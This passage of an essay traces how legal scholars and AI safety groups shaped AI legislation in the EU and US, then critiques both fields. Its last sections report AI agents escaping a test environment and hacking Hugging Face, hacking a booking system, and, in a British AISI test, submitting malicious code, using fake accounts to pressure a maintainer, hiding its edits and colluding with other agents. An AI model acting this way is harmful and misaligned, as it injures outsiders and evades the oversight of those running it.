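| Reducing risks | Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI research, and policy on advanced AI |
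| Governance within companies | Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel | Politics, AI governance and computer science |

Only two of the thirteen were law professors, and both worked on copyright. People with ties to the AI safety community were prominent in the groups that dealt with severe risks. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was by then one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, and Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute. Few of the thirteen did technical alignment research for a living, so this influence came mostly from the wider AI safety network. Schaake was a member of the European Parliament at the time of the robotics vote.

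Lawyers played a larger part in the Code than the list of chairs suggests. Christoph Winter, the lawyer who directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), advised the AI Office on legal aspects of the Code, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Legal advice matters here because the Code can explain duties in the Act but cannot create new ones. The Commission's own lawyers also worked on the text, and Winter's contribution is not public. His institute is close to the AI safety community, so his appointment is not simply a success for the older field of AI and robotics law.

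The final Code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, who must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also set risk levels in advance and explain what they will do when a model reaches one.

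That last requirement can be traced to "responsible scaling policies", which the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center promoted in 2023. Under such a policy, a company decides beforehand what protection it needs at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic adopted one that September, and other companies followed. By the time of the Code, leading developers had already promised to do much of what it requires. Its main effect on them may be that they now have to explain any broken promises to a regulator.

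Companies also had a say in drafting the Code. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, but model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Advocates of fundamental rights did less well. An early draft required every developer of these models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft made this optional. Under the final Code, developers should still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always consider. Supporters of the change could argue that discrimination usually depends on how someone uses a model, and that the high-risk rules address it in those uses.

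But the EU has postponed those rules, while the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In its *Artificial Intelligence Annual Guide 2025*, the Irish law firm MHC expected the AI Office to start requesting information and perhaps opening investigations once its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A city that uses AI to decide who gets benefits will not have to assess the effect on people's rights until December 2027.

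## How far did each community shape American legislation?

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so either community's influence would appear mostly in state statutes and in federal bills that may never pass. As in Europe, the relevant evidence is shared wording, official roles and timing. Legal scholars started about ten years before alignment researchers, and their best-known proposal was for a new federal agency.

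### The robotics commission

Calo made that proposal in 2014, in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by Brookings. Toyota drivers had complained that their cars accelerated by themselves, and some experts suspected the software. The road safety agency lacked the expertise to check it, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought borrowing engineers could not work as a long-term strategy. Other agencies had similar trouble. The aviation regulator took up the privacy problems of drones only under heavy outside pressure, and the communications regulator had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequency.

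The commission would have been small, with a handful of engineers working alongside experts in law and policy. It would have directed research money, advised agencies and legislators, and filed briefs in court cases about complicated machines. It would not have made rules, at least at first, because Calo thought it much too early for an enforcement agency. But he wanted the beginnings of one that could regulate robotics "in earnest" if the technology became as important as cars or railways.

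Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted, given bureaucratic precedent, that Calo's good intentions would last. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticized him for leaving out the National Robotics Initiative, the robotics caucus in Congress and the White House's own coordination work. Calo had partly anticipated this criticism. He conceded that existing bodies could hold the expertise, but thought that spreading it among them would make less and less sense as robotics grew.

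Calo's own examples suggest why Congress didn't act. The United States created its railway and radio agencies after those technologies had begun causing problems on a large scale. In 2014 robots outside factories and the armed forces were still what he called "a fledgling industry", and no accident had made a commission seem urgent.

### Driverless cars

States were already legislating on driverless cars. Nevada passed the first such law in 2011, after lobbying by Google, but defined the cars too broadly. The law covered any car in which AI replaced a human operator, which could have included ordinary cars that brake by themselves to avoid a crash. Nevada had to repeal the definition and write another. Calo thought better advice would have prevented the mistake.

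Bryant Walker Smith, who spoke at We Robot in 2013 and taught law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, was probably the legal scholar with the most influence on legislation on automated vehicles. In 2012 he reviewed an international road treaty, federal regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and concluded that automated vehicles were probably already legal in the United States, with exceptions such as a New York rule that drivers keep a hand on the wheel. His conclusion meant that states did not have to legalise the cars and could concentrate on who counts as the driver and who pays after a crash.

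Smith also served on the engineering committee that in 2014 published the six levels of driving automation, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The federal road safety agency adopted the levels in 2016, and several states, including Nevada, later wrote them into statutes. This meets all three tests, since Smith had a role, the levels came before the statutes, and the statutes use the same terms. But the committee also included engineers from the car industry, and lawmakers may have trusted the levels because they came from engineers.

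He had less success with a model statute that lawyers controlled. He was its reporter, or lead drafter, and the Uniform Law Commission approved it in 2019. It would have required a company to declare itself responsible for each automated vehicle, and would have treated that company as the driver under traffic law. State legislatures largely ignored it. By then, carmakers and technology companies had spent years lobbying for state laws that suited them.

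### A workshop and some hearings

By 2016, AI and robotics law had the attention of at least some people in government. The White House held four public workshops on AI that year. The first, on law and governance, took place on 24 May at the University of Washington's law school, and Calo's Tech Policy Lab co-hosted it. A month earlier, participants at We Robot had discussed a paper on institutional options for governing robots by Aaron Mannes, a science fellow at the Department of Homeland Security.

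The White House report that followed in October did not recommend a robotics commission. It advised agencies to bring in senior technical experts when regulating AI products, and noted that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI would be unwise at the time. Alignment researchers had no more success. Another of the workshops, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control, but the report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Neither community's access to the White House in 2016 led to a law.

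Members of Congress also invited legal scholars to testify. Calo spoke to senators about drones and privacy in 2013, and Hartzog told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that transparency and efforts to reduce bias were only half measures. The same subcommittee had heard Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell that July. A few days before Hartzog appeared, its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, announced a plan for an independent body to license advanced AI, so his testimony can't have been the source. An invitation to testify shows that a scholar had access, but senators often invite people who already agree with them.

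Mary Anne Franks, a We Robot regular and the discussant for the papers on automated law enforcement, had more success on a narrower subject. By 2016 she had helped legislators in more than two dozen states and in the federal government draft laws against sharing intimate images without consent. These laws were about sexual privacy, though, and owed little to robotics law as a field.

### Colorado and automated decisions

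Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad American statute on discrimination by automated systems, a subject that legal scholars had studied for years. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and similar matters.

Suppose a landlord used software to screen tenants. Under the Act as passed, the landlord would have had to tell applicants about the software, assess its effects every year, and take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A rejected applicant could have asked for the reasons, corrected wrong data and, where feasible, appealed to a human. The software's maker would have had its own duty of care and an obligation to give the landlord the information needed for the assessment. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the Act, so the applicant could not have sued under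 it.

Several of these ideas appear in earlier scholarship. Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that people need notice and a meaningful hearing when a computer decides their case. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst showed in 2016 how software can discriminate without anyone intending it, and why such discrimination would be hard to address under employment law. Researchers at the AI Now Institute set out a method for algorithmic impact assessments in 2018. The duty of reasonable care comes from ordinary negligence law rather than from specialists.

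The more immediate sources of Colorado's law were political. Its sponsors worked from a similar bill in Connecticut, and legislators from many states had been meeting to compare drafts. Like the EU's AI Act, the law distinguishes makers from users and has a category for high-risk systems. Scholars had supplied much of the vocabulary, but it reached Colorado through too many intermediaries to be credited to any one article. Kaminski, who has written about the right to contest AI decisions, teaches at the University of Colorado, but that doesn't establish a direct link.

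The Act never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and technology companies lobbied against it. The legislature first delayed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law keeps the notices, explanations and human review but drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. The surviving provisions are closest to Citron's 2008 argument, while the duty to assess harm in advance was harder to keep, as in Europe.

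### SB 1047

The AI safety community's influence is much easier to trace. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In that state, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that back it and often help to write it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic policy; the youth-led group Encode Justice; and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so a technical safety researcher was close to the drafting.

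SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill was aimed at "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and not at far smaller harms such as an unfair hiring decision.

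Lawyers still influenced how the duties worked. The bill at first required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. After criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", the standard from negligence law, and limited the state's power to sue before harm had occurred. Lessig, whose work on code had inspired many robotics scholars, signed a letter supporting the bill with Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

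OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Hacker had made a similar argument in Europe. At that point, the safety groups had enough influence to write a bill and get it through a legislature, but not enough to make it law.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

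Newsom then commissioned a report on regulating frontier models, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former justice of the California Supreme Court. The final report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside checks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener had introduced a modest bill, SB 53, that January, and in July he expanded it in line with the report. Encode, Economic Security Project Action and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, sponsored the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

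SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law drops the earlier bill's requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and undergo audits. The framework closely resembles the responsible scaling policies that companies had already adopted, so the law mainly requires them to publish such policies and penalizes them for misleading statements.

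Alex Bores, a state legislator with a computer science degree, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee developers.

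### From California to Congress

The best evidence of the safety groups' influence is a federal bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as SB 53 does, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the list of crimes that a model might commit without human oversight. Its list of critical safety incidents also includes a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer" to get round monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Alignment researchers run such tests, and whoever wrote the exception probably knew about them.

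The FRONTIER Act also makes California's wording stricter. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so a developer would have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody.

But other parts of the bill come from legal thinking. Under the bill, a developer has reduced risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. American judges use a similar comparison to decide whether a product's design is defective. The system of inspection comes from a 2019 proposal by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, for "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and judges them by results.

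Under the FRONTIER Act, such a regulator is called an independent verification organisation. It would submit its tests and methods to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who could license it only if it was independent of the AI industry. It would then assess the largest developers. If a model later turned out to be unacceptably dangerous because a company had protected it badly, the verifier could lose its licence for missing the problem, but could keep it if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the company ignored.

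The main ideas can be sorted by where they came from:

| Idea | Main source | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in deaths or dollars | AI safety groups, through SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER |
| Published safety frameworks | Alignment evaluators and companies | SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER |
| Reports of deception or loss of control | Alignment research, in a form familiar from other safety laws | SB 53, RAISE, FRONTIER |
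| Licensed private verifiers | A law professor and an AI company's policy staff | FRONTIER, MONITOR |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employment law | SB 1047, SB 53 |
| Liability to third parties | Tort law | SAFE AI Act |

The division is less clean than it looks in the table, because safety groups employ lawyers. When the bill came out in July 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collected praise for it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode's general counsel and an institute for AI evaluation said the sponsors had listened to feedback. A politician's press release naturally leaves out critics, but this one shows who was involved. Most of the people quoted work on AI policy for a living, and the release presents nobody as a law professor or an alignment researcher.

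### Three federal bills

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer text. On 4 June 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, ArcaMax reported. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), the draft did not cover most organisations that use AI, so it would have had little effect on a landlord using tenant-screening software. Trahan and Obernolte then turned its main rules for frontier models into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July.

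Some critics thought the bill too weak. *Congress moves at tech pace* complained that it had dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers, even though it created a confidential way to report incidents. An employee could be fired for telling the government about a danger. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the government would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

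By early December the FRONTIER Act had two rivals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised version of it. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. One of the rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

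The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help with the problem Karnow described in 1996, an injury that no human's carelessness caused, but the draft covers only frontier models. The government could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, an idea that comes from worries about AI improving itself and has no counterpart in robotics law. Most of the duties would begin after 18 months.

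### Who may overrule the states?

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption, and AI companies want it to do so because, they argue, they can't comply with fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress might abolish the state rules and put little or nothing in their place. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's for criticism.

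Legal expertise matters in this dispute because an executive order cannot simply cancel a state statute, and any federal law has to specify which state rules it displaces. In December 2025 the Institute for Law & AI published Bullock's commentaries on legal obstacles to the order, how to exempt "generally applicable" laws, and how preemption should be done.

The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected to the preemption. The July bill overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the change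 answered Public Knowledge's main concern, and the group now supports the bill. This public acknowledgment from a sponsor is strong evidence that the group influenced the bill.

Even so, the July version would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. In September a group of safety and consumer organisations wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards that left states free to go further (ARI, 2026). All three sponsors of SB 1047, or their successors, signed the letter. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. By December none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

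### Did the regulator come from Calo's commission?

Trahan told the House committee responsible for her bill that federal AI governance was "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. Calo had called it "piecemeal" in 2014 and had wanted one body with enough engineers to advise everyone else. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026) would put a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the standards agency NIST, which seems to be a modest version of his idea.

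The history suggests a source other than Calo's proposal. The government already had a centre of this kind at NIST, the former AI Safety Institute, which was modelled on Britain's and where Christiano had worked. Calo had considered placing robotics expertise at NIST but preferred a new body. He also opposed giving his commission enforcement powers at the start, while the regulators in the 2026 bills could block a model.

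Other proposals are closer to the 2026 bills than Calo's commission is. In 2016, Scherer proposed an agency to certify AI systems, and in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's government. Calo's proposal was an early argument for public expertise, but neither the powers nor the institutions in the federal bills seem to come from it.

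### Companies, escapes and voters

Neither community had much success when large companies firmly opposed it. Google got its driverless car law in Nevada, while opposition from companies helped to defeat SB 1047 and delay Colorado's Act. Companies also write their own bills, and the safety community's wording had spread so widely that a company could use it for a weaker law. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the draft used the familiar threshold of 50 people or $1 billion to limit the government, since officials could block a model only if a harm of that size was foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make it harder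 to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

Incidents also mattered a great deal. The week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape as a reason for the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Another bill, unveiled the same week, would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

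The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes safety reports, outside audits and incident reporting in the June draft, so these provisions can't have come from the July escape. The escape more plausibly explains why stronger bills followed and why politicians lost interest in overriding the states. Without the safety groups' two years of work on California bills, Congress would probably still have reacted in 2026, but it would have had no tested definition of a catastrophic risk to copy.

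Voters also wanted the next president to support slowing AI down, according to a Transformer poll published in December. Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, credits several influences in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about an existential threat for years, but he also cited that summer's loss of control over AI agents and the companies' own requests for regulation.

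All of this influence was on proposed legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three main frontier AI bills were still proposals in early December.

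## What did each field overlook, and why?

Critics, including some insiders, said that legal scholars kept repeating one another and that alignment researchers rarely listened to anyone outside their own circle. Then in July 2026 an AI model that the British government was testing attacked a real software project, and people from both fields had to explain what had gone wrong.

### Did legal scholars repeat one another?

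Goanta and colleagues argued that lawyers can ask only so many questions about bringing robots into society and give only so many answers. If most pairings of question and answer have already been published, there should be a good reason to publish another article. But the literature had grown so fast that authors could easily miss earlier work.

Rosca and colleagues used their topic model to look for repetition in the HeinOnline collection. The model had estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic, so the group could compare two articles by comparing these shares. They used a standard formula called cosine similarity:

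similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two articles' shares of topic i. The score ranges from 0, for two articles with no topic in common, to 1, for two with the same mix of topics. For example, an article that is 80 percent about weapons and 20 percent about liability scores 0.99 against one that is 70 percent about weapons and 30 percent about liability. An article that is half about weapons and half about liability scores 0.5 against one that is half about weapons and half about copyright.

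The group calculated a similarity score for every pair of articles, over 7.4 million in all, and then checked 25 pairs by hand. They chose five articles on different topics and matched each with five others, whose scores ranged from about 0.55 to nearly 1. A legal expert who co-wrote the paper ranked the 25 pairs by similarity without knowing the scores. The expert looked at titles, research questions, the angle each article took, and whether one cited the other. The expert's ranking and the program's had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

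Pairs that scored 0.85 or lower had little in common. One pair, for example, matched an article on copyright in source code with one on copyright in what machines produce. Pairs above 0.90 had much more in common. Two articles on autonomous weapons, from 2013 and 2014, both discussed proportionality, necessity and the role of subjective judgment in war. Some of the very similar pairs cited each other and some did not. A few had been published too close together for a citation to be possible, but in other cases the group expected a citation and found none. It did not name those pairs or say how many there were.

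A check this small shows that the program ranks similarity better than chance, but little more. With 25 pairs, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. Only ten of the pairs scored above 0.85, and because the group picked the pairs to cover the range, they don't show how common repetition is among the other seven million. The score also measures subject matter, not conclusions, so two articles could score 0.99 even if one calls autonomous weapons lawful and the other argues for a ban.

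The citations that Harris traced are better evidence of overlooked work. Solum, for example, did not cite the earlier essays on machine personhood. Some repetition is also useful in law, because an answer under Californian law may be wrong in England, and a new statute can make an old answer obsolete.

Goanta and colleagues blamed publication incentives for part of the problem. Writing on a fashionable subject can bring a scholar reputation or grants, while reviewing earlier work brings less of either. Student editing probably makes this worse, because a second-year law student who picks articles for a law review is unlikely to know what a political scientist wrote about robots in 1981.

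### Personhood and machines with bodies

Lawyers may also have spent too long on robot personhood. More than 150 experts joined a public argument over the European Parliament's brief suggestion of electronic personality, and Solum's essay got most of its citations a quarter of a century after he wrote it.

But personhood was a small part of the literature. It was one of the 32 topics that Rosca and colleagues could identify, and its leading words were "person", "human", "child", "life" and "moral". Neither "robot" nor "machine" was among the top ten, so some of those articles were probably about children or animals. Patents, privacy, surveillance and financial regulation each had a topic too.

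Speculative work on personhood also turned out to be useful to law reformers. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, covers causation, intent, opacity and training data before ending with legal personality. The commission thought personality might one day fill "liability gaps", but it doubted that current systems were advanced enough to need it. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) reports that the commission defined these gaps as cases where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission admitted the idea might seem futuristic but pointed out that academics had already considered it.

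The complaint about physical robots is stronger, since no paper on We Robot's first programme had "artificial intelligence" in its title. Still, driverless cars were on the road and could kill people, and courts compensate broken bones more readily than lost data. Alignment researchers also used robots as examples, such as the cleaning robot that Amodei and his colleagues imagined in 2016.

### Late to general-purpose models

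Lawyers find it harder to answer the criticism that they were late to address general-purpose models and loss of human control. Calo set highly capable AI aside in 2015, and in 2024 Arbel, Tokson and Lin still complained that legal scholars mostly wrote about particular uses of AI.

Scherer did address loss of control, but few lawyers followed him. The delay was shorter for general-purpose models. Hardly anyone outside the technology industry used a language model before the end of 2022, and Hacker was writing about how to regulate them in 2023. Others then applied older doctrines. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* (2025) asks when a company that uses AI agents could be liable for "negligent hiring" or "negligent supervision", as if the agents were staff. Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that negligence should be the basis of liability for developers of general-purpose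 models. Ramakrishnan says product liability does not adequately cover, among other things, a company's internal use of a model and private access for selected outsiders, both of which became important in 2026.

### Whose law?

Most of the legal scholarship in the usual databases comes from Europe and North America, but these databases overrepresent those regions. Rosca and colleagues kept only articles in English. Their 7,436,296 scores exactly match the number of pairs that 3,857 articles would produce, so the language filter seems to have removed at most 74 of the original 3,931. HeinOnline's collection was therefore almost entirely in English even before filtering. A Brazilian or Chinese scholar who wrote about AI for a domestic journal would probably not appear in it.

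That makes the charge difficult to test. We Robot's early speakers came from the United States and Canada, and the founders of the field's best-known institutions worked there or in Europe. But AIRe has correspondents well beyond the West, and the Berlin conference drew several papers from Asia. Nobody seems to have counted what scholars elsewhere published in their own languages. Problems with AI agents also arise outside the West's two largest legal systems. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

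Alignment researchers have a similar blind spot, since the main headcount of their field left out many Chinese groups.

### The case against alignment's small world

The best-known criticism of alignment research is that it is insular. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a community where the people who fund, conduct and check research often know one another well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired former employees of AI safety funders. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Much of the field is based in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where some researchers live with, date and socialise with only one another.

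Personal ties between researchers, including marriages, are not improper in themselves and exist in academia too, but they may let a few people's enthusiasms steer a whole field. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the leaders of Anthropic and to grantmakers who shared their views. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and so kept rediscovering existing methods. The Maastricht group made much the same complaint about lawyers.

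A group of critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The critics feared that a tight-knit group of researchers who already expected AI to be dangerous would make the same mistake with signs of rogue behaviour. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

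Outside reviewers might catch such mistakes, but many alignment researchers don't submit their work to them. In 2023, David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked some of these researchers why. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or that they were too busy.

Defenders of alignment researchers say that the speed of AI development and the need for access to leading models left them little choice. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university could afford, and companies kept the best models closed. American federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so non-profits turned to donors who cared about it. Peer review in computer science was also working poorly. So many overworked reviewers were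 using ChatGPT to review papers that a leading conference published a statement condemning the practice.

This explains why the work moved out of universities better than it explains why so few outsiders checked it. A team that posts a paper the day it is finished can still send it to a sceptic in another field. Limited access is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Companies also check some claims more strictly than others. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar for publishing was much lower for work on AI's benefits than for work on its downsides.

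The field has probably become less closed since then, as most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences now come from people with no link to a known safety organisation.

### Safety and ethics researchers seldom write together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, tries to measure how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and selected those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

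Their main figure, that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, covers only authors with at least two papers in the collection, about a fifth of the total. When they linked papers by shared authors instead, the share was 71.2 percent.

The divide is real but less complete than one might infer from the 83.1 percent figure, because slightly more than half of those repeat authors had used terms from both lists. The paper also reports that contact between the camps depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes from one camp to the other. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of that concentration arises because some researchers have a great many co-authors. A better sign of separation is the share of safety–ethics pairs within five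 steps of each other, which was 16.9 percent, against 21.5 percent with random labels.

The study is about ethics and leaves out law almost entirely. None of the twelve conferences it covers is a legal one, though some lawyers publish at one of them, FAccT. The study also excludes preprints, where much alignment research first appears. Its results therefore don't establish how often alignment researchers work with lawyers.

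### What happened in July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see what the models could do at their best, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

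In 10 of the runs, an agent targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The worst case involved an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 looked up the project's maintainers, submitted a malicious change to the code, and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

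The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour and found no lasting harm.

A faulty prompt was partly to blame, because in some runs it made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. But the agent also attacked outsiders in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had given it instructions for or against deceiving people.

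### What the lawyers had ready

On 7 July, less than three weeks before the agents' first attack, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published its final statement on who is liable under English law when AI causes harm, as Freshfields reports. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the taskforce. The page for the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, lists an expert group that included Ryan Abbott, who had also advised the European Commission. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", so the lack of a body does not exclude Mythos 5.

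If English law applies and the maintainer wants to sue, the first legal question is whether AISI is vicariously liable, meaning liable for another's wrong even if AISI itself was careful. It could have been if a human employee had created the fake accounts in the course of the job, but it cannot be for an AI agent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the UKJT's reasoning that vicarious liability needs a person who is liable in the first place, and an AI system is not a person. The answer therefore depends on legal personhood, even though the personhood debate was supposed to be a distraction.

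The maintainer could still argue that AISI's own staff were careless. The American idea of negligent supervision fits well, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Negligent hiring fits badly, because it applies when an employer fails to check an agent beforehand, and the purpose of this test was to check the agents.

A claim based on the agent's lies would probably fail. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that a person can be liable for deceit by AI if they adopted or authorised what it said, but AISI had never authorised the fake accounts.

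Liability could also fall on either AISI or Anthropic. The UKJT thought a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, which suggests Anthropic would be liable. But the UKJT also thought that developers of general-purpose models would usually be less exposed when the harm comes from someone else's unforeseeable use. AISI had turned off the filters here, so liability could shift to it.

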